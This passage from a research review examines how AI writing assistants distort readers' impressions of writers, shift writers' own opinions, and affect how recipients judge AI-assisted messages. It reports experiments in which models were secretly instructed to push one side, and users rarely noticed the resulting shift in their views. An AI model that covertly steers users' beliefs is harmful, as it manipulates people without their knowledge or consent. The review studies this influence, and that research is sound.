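Writers liked the reranked paragraphs less, preferring them to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also reduced the gains in clarity and confidence, which writers valued, by about 27% each. Readers who find a paragraph confident and clear also tend to find its writer more extreme, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. A company that judges its writing assistant by how often people accept its drafts would have little reason to use reranking.

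### Trust and persuasion

The changes in readers' impressions could also affect how they behave. Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game. Each reader received 20 pence and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. Readers were told that the writer would receive three times that amount and could send some of it back. On average, readers gave 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, even though they didn't know it was.

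In another experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved their ratings 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The effect of one paragraph on one reader is small, but writers use these tools very widely.

The researchers selected pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment in which AI had changed readers' impressions either very little or a great deal. The advantage in trust was 0.58 pence for the pairs with little change and 2.49 pence for those with a large change. The advantage in persuasion was 2.87 points for the pairs with a large change, and there was no reliable advantage for the others.

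Röttger and colleagues infer from this that the distortion increases trust and persuasion, rather than AI help as such, but the way they selected the pairs makes that hard to establish. They ranked them by the average change across 20 attributes, including how clear and informative the text was, so a "highly distorted" paragraph may simply have been much better written. AI also changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. Readers may have trusted and agreed with these AI paragraphs more mainly because the alternatives were poor, rather than because the opinions were exaggerated.

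### Why one study found neutrality and the other extremity

In one study, heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays about money, but in another, AI made people writing about politics seem more extreme. The difference probably comes from the information each model had about the writer's opinion, though neither research team tested this.

In the money experiment, participants could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, or could ask for a middling thesis. A chatbot that isn't given a position will usually present several. In the political experiment, the model always received the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph. It could then fill 100 to 150 words with arguments for the writer's side, and little in the input would lead it to include doubts that the writer had not mentioned. Bullet points give a model a direction and some reasons but few qualifications, and AI exaggerated people's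 positions most when it worked from bullet points.

Someone who leans slightly towards a proposal might therefore get an even-handed essay if they type only the question, but one firmly in favour if they enter an agreement rating of 65.

The essays about self-driving cars complicate this explanation, because the models had the student's full draft and still softened some arguments. One student had written that these cars would be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini limited this claim to "the near term" and recommended further testing of the technology. The researchers describe the models' edits as leaning towards support for self-driving cars. Such a lean would soften arguments against the cars and strengthen arguments for them. Röttger and colleagues used 100 propositions balanced between left and right, so leans on particular topics may have largely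 cancelled out in their averages.

The studies also differed in other ways that could matter. People can easily answer "Does money lead to happiness?" with "up to a point", while a proposal to make vaccination mandatory calls for a yes or a no. A model sorted the money essays into three categories, whereas people rated the political paragraphs on a continuous scale. The evidence for extremity is also stronger, because it compares two texts by the same writer and does not depend on who chose to use AI heavily. To settle the matter, researchers could record people's opinions on one set of questions and then randomly vary whether they give those opinions to the model.

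### Does a writer's approval show that a text is faithful?

In 52.1% of the cases where writers in the political study preferred the AI paragraph, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Yet readers formed less accurate impressions of the writers from the AI versions. Both can be true because writers know things about their own views that readers don't. A writer who mostly supports a policy may accept a forceful sentence as a good summary, taking their reservations as understood, but a reader who doesn't know about those reservations will think the writer fully supports the policy.

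Writers may also fail to notice that a model has influenced them. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote about the effects of social media using an autocomplete tool with a hidden bias for or against it, then watched a replay with an interviewer. They often began judging the tool's suggestions before working out their own ideas. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, and did not notice the tool's influence. Across 1,291 recorded writing sessions, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even when text accepted directly from the tool was excluded. The tool used a model based on GPT-3, and its bias was deliberately strong.

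Such writers may agree with everything in the finished text, but they have only checked whether they can accept it. It is harder to check whether they would have said the same thing themselves. They might have cared more about an argument the tool never suggested.

Extensive rewording can make a changed claim harder to catch. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one detail in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and asked four language models whether the meaning was the same. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed. When the surrounding sentences were also reworded, it approved 60 of 77, and the other three models became less reliable too. Some of the rewording had probably introduced further changes of meaning, which makes the approvals even less accurate. People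 might do better than the models, though they also tend to read for the general sense.

A writer who understands a stronger claim can still endorse it, and co-writing may have changed what they believe. But their approval is weak evidence that the claim matches what they thought beforehand or what a reader will take from it. It may be even weaker evidence in the political study, because the writers had nothing at stake. Röttger and colleagues expect that people might check more carefully when a text matters to them.

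A more specific check could help. When Kaliutau told the models to check features such as certainty, frequency and cause separately, DeepSeek's wrong approvals fell to 1 of 78. A person could do the same by comparing the draft with the original notes, although none of these studies tested whether that works. It is easier to find out what a reader will understand by asking one. Before sending her apology, Mara could show the draft to a friend and ask how long it suggests she has neglected her brother. If the friend says "for years" and Mara meant one dinner, the sentence needs to change.

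## Does writing with AI change what people believe?

Mara might also keep "for years" in her apology and come to believe it. The message would then match her attitude, but partly because the chatbot had changed it. AI can also make a text misstate an opinion that the writer still holds, so to find out whether the opinion has changed, researchers have to ask people what they think, separately from what they wrote, and compare their answers with those of people who wrote without AI.

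Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, ran the first large experiment of this kind. They asked 1,506 US adults to reply to a post, on a page that looked like Reddit, about whether social media is good for society. They picked this topic because people find it easy to discuss and are less likely to have entrenched views on it. A control group of 507 wrote alone, 508 received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3 arguing that social media is good, and 491 received suggestions arguing that it is bad. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggestion appeared letter by letter, as if someone were writing along. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

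### How the assistant kept to one side

A language model normally continues a text in the direction the text is already taking, so GPT-3 would not have defended one side without instructions. Jakesch and colleagues placed a hidden instruction before each participant's text to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This worked until a participant argued strongly for the other side, at which point the suggestions began to support that side too. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction, just before the participant's last sentence, to write one more sentence in support of the intended view. The software moved this instruction along as the text grew to keep it close to the point where the model had to continue. The researchers also tried fine-tuning the model, but the fine-tuned versions did not keep to one side consistently.

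Raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. The share was 62% when the participant had already begun the sentence, presumably because the opening words limited how it could end.

### Changes in the text and changes of mind

A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences in the finished posts. They classified 38% of the control group's sentences as arguing that social media is bad for society and 28% as arguing that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Both "twice as likely" figures come from logistic regression, where such figures normally describe odds. If they do here, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44% with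 the favourable assistant.

Some people probably accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. The assistant's effect on the text was nearly twice as large among people who took less than 160 seconds as among people who took four to six minutes, but it was clear in both groups. Few people let the assistant write the whole post. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about one in four accepted no suggestions.

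In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the shift of about 0.5 in the text. Some participants had probably accepted sentences without adopting the views in them. The gap may also be partly due to measurement, since one survey answer measures opinion less precisely than an average over five sentences.

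The researchers asked participants only afterwards what they had thought before they started, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. These recollections differed by about 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant people had used, so some participants may have both changed their minds and misremembered their earlier view.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Among those who agreed, 34% thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who disagreed.

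### A larger test on divisive topics

The 2023 experiment covered a single topic and had no reliable record of what people had believed beforehand. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people, that addressed both problems. The team includes four of the five researchers who ran the 2023 experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

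In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without an assistant. Everyone then answered a survey with the question about testing hidden among unrelated ones.

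On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group. The scale ran from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 meaning "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The average would shift by half a point if half the people moved one step and the rest stayed put. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

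The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. According to Dolan, people who used it moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not. This is better evidence than the 2023 survey because it compares people's attitudes with their own earlier answers.

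Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers expected warnings to help, since similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and others straight after it. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who weren't warned. "Nothing helped," team member Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings in Röttger and colleagues' political study also failed to change which text writers chose. Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each biased suggestion.

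The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. These participants weren't randomly assigned to accept nothing, so they can't be compared directly with the control group. But this selection probably makes the shift look smaller, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the social media experiment accepted fewer suggestions. A group that accepted none should therefore lean away from the AI's position.

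### Information, self-persuasion or self-perception

Several things could lead Mara to believe that she has neglected her brother for years. The chatbot's sentence may persuade her with information, by reminding her of other dinners she missed. Or, once the sentence is in her message, she may look for reasons to justify it and convince herself. Psychologists call this self-persuasion, and it can be powerful because arguments that people produce or elaborate themselves influence them more than other people's arguments. One version relies on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something one doesn't believe, which people can relieve by starting to believe it.

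She may also have reread the message and concluded that this must be how she sees things. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1972, people without a firm attitude may infer one from their own behaviour, much as an observer would.

The explanations lead to different expectations about the 2026 experiments:

| Explanation | Reading a list of arguments first | Accepting no suggestions | Learning that the assistant was biased |
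|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Should work about as well as co-writing | Should make little difference | Should weaken the effect |
| Self-persuasion | Should work less well | Should prevent the effect, unless writers use the ideas in their own words | Should do little once people have found their own reasons |
| Self-perception | Should work less well | Should prevent the effect, unless writers' own sentences lean the same way | Should weaken the effect, if people then see the text as partly the AI's |
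| **What happened** | Worked less well | Did not prevent the effect | Did not weaken the effect |

The comparison with the list is the best evidence that information is not the whole explanation. But co-writing wasn't the only difference between the two groups. People given the list could skim it and forget it, while co-writers kept seeing suggestions at the cursor as they thought about the question. A stricter test would have some people write nothing and watch a replay of someone else's session, with the same suggestions at the same moments.

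Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the idea that the assistant influenced people by giving them information. In their experiment, the assistant affected what people wrote from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it concerns the opinions in the text, and accepting one suggestion can change the opinion a first sentence expresses without persuading the writer.

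People who accepted no suggestions could still have persuaded themselves by putting the suggested ideas into their own words. This fits what Bhat and colleagues found in records from the social media experiment, where the odds that people mentioned a topic in text they typed themselves were 1.65 times as high after a suggestion on that topic. Some of this link probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions, because autocomplete continues whatever the person has already begun to write about.

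Interviews in the same study include examples of more than one process. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people and then added a personal experience, saying, "I wanted to elaborate on 'why' I said it", which is close to self-persuasion. Another said a suggestion "kinda convinced me that the cons are more", which sounds more like ordinary persuasion. Two participants who disagreed with their assistant wrote arguments against it. For people like them, a biased suggestion might even strengthen the view it opposes.

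The warnings given after writing failed, which is some evidence against the self-perception explanation. If people inferred their attitude from their essay, learning that a biased assistant had steered it should have made them rely on it less. But most participants did not believe that the assistant had influenced them, so they may have seen no reason to discount what they had written.

On balance, the data fit explanations in which people do something with the suggested ideas better than the explanation that they simply learn from them. The data don't distinguish self-persuasion from self-perception, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify a mechanism. Williams-Ceci also mentioned biased scanning, which means that the suggested arguments come to mind more easily when people reach the survey question. Biased scanning would fit all three results in the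 table, and it would suggest that the effect could fade once people think about something else.

### Judging job candidates

Attitudes towards a person may respond differently from opinions about policy. Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) tested this in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*. Their 672 participants read equally strong résumés from Jennifer and John, two invented candidates for a financial analyst job. They then wrote about 150 words on each candidate with an autocomplete tool based on GPT-4o. The tool's suggestions about John were always neutral. Its suggestions about Jennifer were neutral, stressed warmth ("friendly and approachable") or stressed competence ("confident in financial analysis"), depending on the participant's group.

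About 39% of the words in participants' evaluations of Jennifer came from the tool. Those who had received competence suggestions rated her as less warm and less friendly than the control group did, and fewer of them thought they would enjoy working with her. They did not rate her leadership or confidence reliably higher. However, participants could see their written evaluations while giving these ratings, so someone who had just written "takes charge too much" may have copied that judgement without having formed a lasting impression.

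The effects on decisions were weaker still. With competence suggestions, 44.6% of participants chose Jennifer, compared with 41.5% with neutral suggestions and 39.7% with warm ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The average salary participants proposed for Jennifer was $984 below John's with neutral suggestions, $671 below with warm ones and $356 below with competence ones. Only the $356 gap was not statistically significant, which doesn't show that it was reliably smaller than the other two. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that competence suggestions eliminated the salary gap.

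If people adopt attitudes because they have written them down, those who accept more suggestions should usually change more. In this experiment, Liu and colleagues found no consistent link between how many suggestions people accepted and either the salary they proposed for Jennifer or whether they hired her. But the effects were so small that a link would have been hard to detect.

### Suggestions that go against expectations

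Baumler and Daumé (2026), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, studied what happens when suggestions push against a common assumption. They had 414 people complete short stories on a phone, and most of these participants saw up to three suggestions for the next word, as on an ordinary phone keyboard. In some stories the model's suggestions matched gender stereotypes, and in others they challenged them. The table shows how many male characters participants wrote for every female one:

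| Character | No suggestions | Suggestions of a man | Suggestions of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Detective | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

When the AI suggested a woman, the stories changed considerably, but men still outnumbered women. Suggesting a man made no statistically reliable difference, even for presidents, because most people who gave the president a gender chose a man without the suggestion. In the detective story, participants were also less likely to accept a suggested word if it made the character a woman.

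Baumler and Daumé estimate that the model would have to suggest a woman 52.2% of the time for 26.3% of the detectives to be women, which was the actual share in the United States in 2023. This assumes that the effect grows linearly between the two extremes they tested.

This study measured stories rather than beliefs, and a person can write about a female president without changing their mind. But it suggests that an assistant may have little visible effect when its bias matches that of most of its users. It also shows that even when all the suggestions push in one direction, they don't simply replace people's expectations.

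Single-word suggestions may also influence writers only weakly. Baumler and Daumé cite the essay experiment by Dhillon and colleagues as evidence that longer suggestions have a stronger effect on the opinions people express.

### Assistants without a planned bias

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in the main experiments. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how much a biased assistant could change people's opinions, and they needed two hidden instructions to keep GPT-3's suggestions on the assigned side when participants argued for the other. An ordinary autocomplete tool has no such instructions, so when someone starts with a clear opinion, it may be more likely to suggest arguments for that opinion than against it. If self-persuasion works as the 2026 results suggest, this could make people more certain of what they already thought, but the experiments did not test that.

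Models in everyday use also have biases. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research showing that their output still contains implicit biases from the training data after developers add guardrails against explicit ones. An early audit cited by Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3's values were closer to dominant public opinion in the United States than to the values of other cultures. People are less likely to notice this kind of bias than a series of arguments against the death penalty, but the bias is also weaker and less consistent.

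A model with no measurable bias on an issue may have none to pass on to writers. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which students wrote peer reviews in German with AI suggestions. The researchers found no significant gender bias in the suggestions and no corresponding bias in the students' reviews. This result is compatible with the experiments on biased assistants, but it means their effects can't be assumed for every tool and topic. The same paper cites 2025 research in which politically biased models shifted people's opinions and their decisions about how to allocate resources.

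The type of help matters too. In all these experiments on attitudes, suggestions appeared at the cursor while people were still working out what to say. Bhat and colleagues caution that the results may overstate the influence of less intrusive tools, such as a chatbot used for planning. People who ask ChatGPT to edit a finished draft already have their own arguments, so they may be harder to influence. On the other hand, participants in the experiments used the assistant only once, while people may use the same one for years in daily life. Jakesch and colleagues argue that even a slight bias could then add up, especially since millions of people use the same few models and read what others have written with them.

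Whether the effects add up depends on how long each one lasts. Participants took the surveys in the same session as the writing, and Dolan reports that it is still unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change in their participants was probably short-lived and no greater than the changes that advertising ordinarily causes. Baumler and Daumé describe an experiment, not about writing, in which people bid for rental houses with advice from a biased AI. Explanations of the advice made their bids more biased against Black hosts, but the effect disappeared when the AI's suggestions stopped.

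Naaman still takes the political risk seriously, telling Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania" to change the result of an election. A shift in attitudes would have to last until election day and be strong enough to change votes, and the 2026 experiments did not measure whether it does either.

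## How do recipients judge a message when they know or suspect that AI helped?

Mara's brother, Daniel, reads her apology in light of what he knows or guesses about how she wrote it, because he can't see how the chatbot affected the message or her beliefs. She might tell him that AI helped. He might suspect it, perhaps because the apology is smoother than anything she has sent him before. Or he might not suspect it at all, making him a blind reader, like the people in the political study by Röttger and colleagues who trusted AI-assisted writers slightly more than unaided ones. People judge the same words so differently in these situations that findings from one often don't apply to the others.

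### The replicant effect and smart replies

Researchers began to study this before chatbots could write convincing messages. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Hancock and colleagues (2020) defined the subject as communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on someone's behalf. One of their examples was Gmail's suggested replies, which tended to be positive.

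In 2019, a team led by Maurice Jakesch ran three experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants who believed that AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who believed that the hosts had written them. But participants who believed that AI had written some profiles and hosts had written others distrusted the hosts whose profiles they took to be AI-written. Jakesch's team called this the replicant effect.

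Later researchers have used the term more broadly. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) defines it as a decrease in trust when someone suspects that AI was involved, and cites examples from chats, online dating and email. The narrower finding is still useful because it suggests that readers judge AI use as a choice. Guests may wonder why a host didn't bother to write a profile when other hosts did, but if every host uses AI, guests can't learn anything about a particular host from the fact that AI was used. Real inboxes now contain a mix of messages written with and without AI.

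Hohenstein and others (2023) studied live conversations using smart replies, short responses that a program suggests and the user can send with a tap. According to *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy*, on the psychology news site PsyPost, the researchers built a messaging app with Google's suggestions and had pairs of people discuss a policy issue. They randomly decided whether both partners, one or neither could use smart replies. Popular Science's *Sounding like an AI chatbot may hurt your credibility* reports that the suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and could bring partners closer, but only as long as neither suspected the other of using AI.

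The benefit of using smart replies is better established than the harm of being suspected of using them, because the researchers could randomly assign people to use smart replies but couldn't randomly make their partners suspicious. Someone who already finds a partner cold or evasive may suspect that a program is answering, so the poor impression could come before the suspicion.

### How often people think of AI unprompted

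In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) varied what they told readers about how an email was written. In November 2024, they had 647 American adults read an email from an invented person called Alex, who was either a friend sending thanks, a candidate for a nanny job, an applicant for a data analyst job or a colleague giving feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four emails, and the researchers barely edited them. They told one group that Alex had written every word, a second that Alex had generated the whole message with AI and changed nothing, and a third that either could be true. They told the fourth group nothing about how the email was written, and they did not mention AI when recruiting or instructing any of the participants.

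Readers then rated Alex on ten traits, including friendliness, sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into one score, with 0 as the average across all readers:

| What readers learned about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it alone | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who believed Alex had written the email and readers who knew AI had written it differed in their impressions of Alex by 1.69 standard deviations, about twice what researchers usually call a large effect. One reader who knew about the AI wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere." Readers who knew nothing about the email's origin formed the same impression as those who believed Alex had written it.

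Zhu and Molnar also used the scores to estimate how likely the uncertain readers thought it was that AI had written the email. They assumed that these readers weighed the two possibilities by their probability, where p is the probability of AI:

impression when uncertain = (1 − p) × impression if Alex wrote it + p × impression if AI wrote it

With the scores from the table, 0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94), so p is about 0.19. Even readers who had just learned what chatbots can do therefore behaved as if there were only about a one in five chance that Alex had used one. The estimate was lowest for the data analyst application, at 14%, and highest for the nanny application, at 24%.

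But readers may not have calculated this way. Falsely accusing a friend can do more damage than being fooled by one, so some may have suspected AI but given Alex the benefit of the doubt. Zhu and Molnar raise this possibility, and also suggest that people may prefer to believe that those close to them write their own messages. Participants guessed that 34% of the people close to them had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, compared with 42% of all Americans.

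Participants guessed that 42% of Americans write messages with AI, which was about right, since 60% of Americans told YouGov in 2025 that they never write with AI. Zhu and Molnar conclude that people underestimate how common these messages are, because 46% of the participants had used AI for one in the previous two weeks. That conclusion is doubtful, because people who take paid surveys online probably use chatbots more than most. Participants seem to have known roughly how many people write with AI but not applied that knowledge to the email they were reading. The fall from 0.43 to 0.13 when the researchers merely raised the possibility of AI use fits this explanation.

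The researchers ran a second experiment seven months later with 654 people and new messages, including texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that readers still did not suspect AI unless someone mentioned it. Readers who often sent AI-assisted messages were no more suspicious than others, which surprised Molnar.

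In both experiments, readers judged strangers or imaginary friends and had nothing to compare the message with. Daniel has years of Mara's messages, so he might be harder to fool. The experiments are also more than a year old, and suspicion may have grown since.

### Suspicion that carries over

If people become suspicious only when something reminds them of AI, it matters how long the effect of a reminder lasts. Cao and Li tested this in two preregistered experiments in China, published in October 2026 and described in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, a Korean article on AI-written apologies (Lee, 2026). In one, 546 people imagined teaching on an education platform and read an apology from a student. In the other, 561 people imagined being a teacher who had received a letter of thanks. Most participants were students aged 18 to 24.

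The messages came with clear signs of AI involvement, vague signs or none. The clearer the signs, the less sincere participants found the message. After excluding variation explained by other factors, the signs accounted for about 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thanks. These are medium to large effects for social science experiments.

Participants who first watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message, even though it showed no sign of AI. This suspicion made the message seem less sincere and, in the experiment on thanks, made people less willing to return the kindness. Cao and Li call this the sequential replicant effect because the suspicion passes from one message to the next.

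The video about AI that participants watched just before the task also gave them a strong hint about what the researchers were studying, and the letters they judged were from fictional people. The experiments can't show whether someone who saw such a video would still doubt a birthday card several days later. But people see plenty of similar reminders in daily life, such as an advertisement for a writing assistant or a friend who admits to using one. If the effect lasts, some people who write their own messages will be doubted too.

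### Why people think less of the sender

One explanation is that effort makes a signal credible, an idea from the signalling theory that the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s. Suppose that half of those who miss a family dinner are sorry. If an apology takes an uncomfortable hour to write, perhaps 80% of the sorry people and 20% of the others will send one, so four out of five apologies will be sincere. If a chatbot cuts the hour to a minute, 90% of the sorry people and 70% of the others might send one. Even with the same number of people sorry, only 56% of apologies would then be sincere.

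In Zhu and Molnar's second experiment, readers estimated how much time and mental effort had gone into a message and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. Dolan reports that they rated AI-written messages lower on all three. Statistically, mental effort and accuracy together explained the whole penalty. This fits the theory, but the same people gave all the ratings after learning that AI had written the message. Readers who already disapproved of the sender might have given low effort ratings because of that disapproval.

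Liu, Kang and Wei (2023) compared AI help with human help to separate the effect of low effort from dislike of AI. Participants wrote to an imaginary friend called Taylor about something in their lives and received a reply. Each was told that Taylor had written it alone, with AI, or with help from another person. When AI had helped, participants thought Taylor had made less effort, and they felt less satisfied with the friendship and less sure of it. They also judged Taylor less favorably when another person had helped. Much of the penalty may therefore come from handing over the work, whether to AI or to a person.

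Doubts about sincerity are harder to separate from doubts about effort. In 2023, Glikson and Asscher studied apologies in workplaces where colleagues speak different languages. People found apologies less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, when the sender had used AI to write them. There was no clear penalty when AI had given only limited help, such as translating the text or correcting its grammar. Lee reports that Glikson and Asscher think this is because the final wording stayed close to what the sender meant. But someone who only has a text translated has also done most of the writing, so effort could explain the result equally well.

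In December, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (Dunn, 2026) reported that University of Michigan researchers found people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones. Doubts about sincerity can explain the difference, because people often have reasons to fake warmth and seldom have reasons to fake hostility. Effort can't easily explain it, since a chatbot produces an insult as quickly as a compliment. If sincerity is the reason, AI does the most damage to apologies, thanks and congratulations, which are also the messages people find hardest to word.

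Most of these experiments changed only what people knew about identical texts, so poor writing is not the cause. In nine experiments by researchers at the Hebrew University, which Lee also describes, more than 6,000 participants rated empathetic replies and found the same reply more authentic when it was labeled as human-written. These experiments concerned replies from an AI itself, so we can't tell from them how people would judge a friend who had used one.

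People also judge a company's apology less favorably when they believe AI wrote it. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* reports an experiment in which 464 people read a corporate apology that they believed was written by either a human or AI. Those who believed AI wrote it found it less sincere and felt more negative emotions, both of which affected trust and forgiveness. A warm tone made the apology more effective when people believed a human wrote it. Perhaps readers want evidence that someone at the company thought about the people it had harmed.

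People may also take AI use as a sign that the sender could not have written the message alone. Molnar's article *Most People Don't Realize*, published by Katie Couric Media, mentions research in which disclosing AI use made employees seem less competent and job applicants less desirable. Zhu and Molnar's own scores can't confirm this because readers' ratings of the ten traits were so closely correlated. Readers who thought Alex insincere generally also thought Alex unintelligent and unskilled, which looks more like general disapproval than a considered judgement of ability.

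Schilke and Reimann (2025) offer another explanation, based on 13 experiments about work. They argue that disclosing AI use makes people's conduct seem less legitimate, meaning less in line with how others expect them to do the job. If people object mainly because writing with AI breaks a norm, the penalty should fade as the practice becomes ordinary. Lee points out that nobody doubts an apology because its sender used a spellchecker. But if people object because an apology is supposed to take effort, they may keep objecting even when AI-written apologies are common.

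In experiments by Schilke and Reimann, participants with favourable views of technology penalised people less for disclosing AI use, as one would expect if norms matter. But University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, in which the penalty persisted from March 2023 to June 2024. Neither presenting the AI as more human nor describing the work as a collaboration reliably reduced it. However, 15 months is a short time for a norm to change.

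### Messages at work and between friends

People can mind AI help even at work, where templates and assistants are common. PsyPost's *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* describes a survey of 1,158 American professionals by the communication researcher Peter Cardon and others. Each participant read an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals, written with light or heavy AI help. The sender was the participant in some versions and their supervisor in others. Supervisors who relied heavily on AI came across as less sincere, caring and confident. Participants also considered AI less suitable for messages that maintain relationships.

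The purpose of a message seems to matter more than whether people send it at work or in their personal lives. Congratulating a team is part of a manager's job, but the email is meant to show appreciation, like a thank-you note to a friend. Zhu and Molnar found a penalty for AI use in both personal and professional scenarios, and Glikson and Asscher found one for apologies between colleagues.

Readers who only want information may care much less. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which labelling a short nutrition text as AI-written made no meaningful difference to how people rated it. However, only about 42% of those shown the label remembered that the text had named a source. If most readers overlooked the label, even a fairly strong reaction among the rest would have been hard to detect.

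Findings on journalism are also mixed. A review that Lee mentions found no consistent drop in trust across ten studies that isolated the effect of disclosing AI use in news. Daniel can't check Mara's remorse the way a reader can check a claim about vitamins, which doesn't require knowing how long the writer worked on it.

### Judging oneself and others

Many people who think less of others for sending AI-written messages send such messages themselves. Nearly half of Zhu and Molnar's first sample had recently done so. Purcell and others (2024) asked people how acceptable they found AI in communication and how much they expected themselves and others to use it. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports that people preferred open use to secret use and expected others to rely on AI more than they would themselves.

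The research included 477 British and 765 American adults, who considered AI-assisted text, audio and video, according to PsyPost. Setionago describes the result as an overestimate of other people's reliance. That may be right, since most people can't use AI less than most other people do. But participants could also have underestimated their own future use, or reported less than they expected because they thought using AI reflected badly on them.

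This finding need not conflict with the lack of suspicion that Zhu and Molnar found, because the two teams asked different questions. People can believe that others use AI a lot and still not think of it when a particular friend writes to thank them.

People also have an innocent reason to judge their own AI use more leniently. Someone who has used a chatbot knows whether they were sorry, what they asked for and how carefully they read the draft. A recipient who learns only that "AI wrote it" knows none of this and may imagine the laziest possible use. Zhu and Molnar's readers did not have to guess, because they learned that Alex had changed nothing. We can therefore infer little from the large penalty in that study about how Daniel would react if Mara told him she had thought hard about the line on work before keeping it.

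### Telling, keeping quiet and being found out

Recipients generally trust people less when they disclose that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann found this across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, recruiters and investors. Different wording did not prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making disclosure compulsory. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

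Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found what they call a disclosure paradox. In their experiment with 547 people, as Lee summarises it, participants said it was important to disclose AI use but gave lower ratings to texts that disclosed it. The researchers warn that this rewards people for hiding AI use. Molnar made a similar point to Dolan, arguing that people who use AI heavily can appear more articulate without any penalty "unless they admit that they used AI. And why would they?"

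Their incentive can be put as simple arithmetic. Let D be the trust a person loses by telling, E the larger loss if someone exposes them, and q the chance of exposure. Keeping quiet costs less on average when:

q × E < D

If exposure does one and a half times as much harm as disclosure, senders can expect less harm from staying silent as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. The chance is probably far lower for a single email to a stranger, since Zhu and Molnar's readers seldom suspected AI help.

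Between people who know each other well, the risk of discovery builds up over many messages. If each message carries an independent 2% chance of discovery, a person who sends 50 has a 64% chance of being found out at least once. Discovery may also make the recipient doubt earlier messages, including those the sender wrote alone. Daniel might start to doubt the condolences Mara sent him two years ago.

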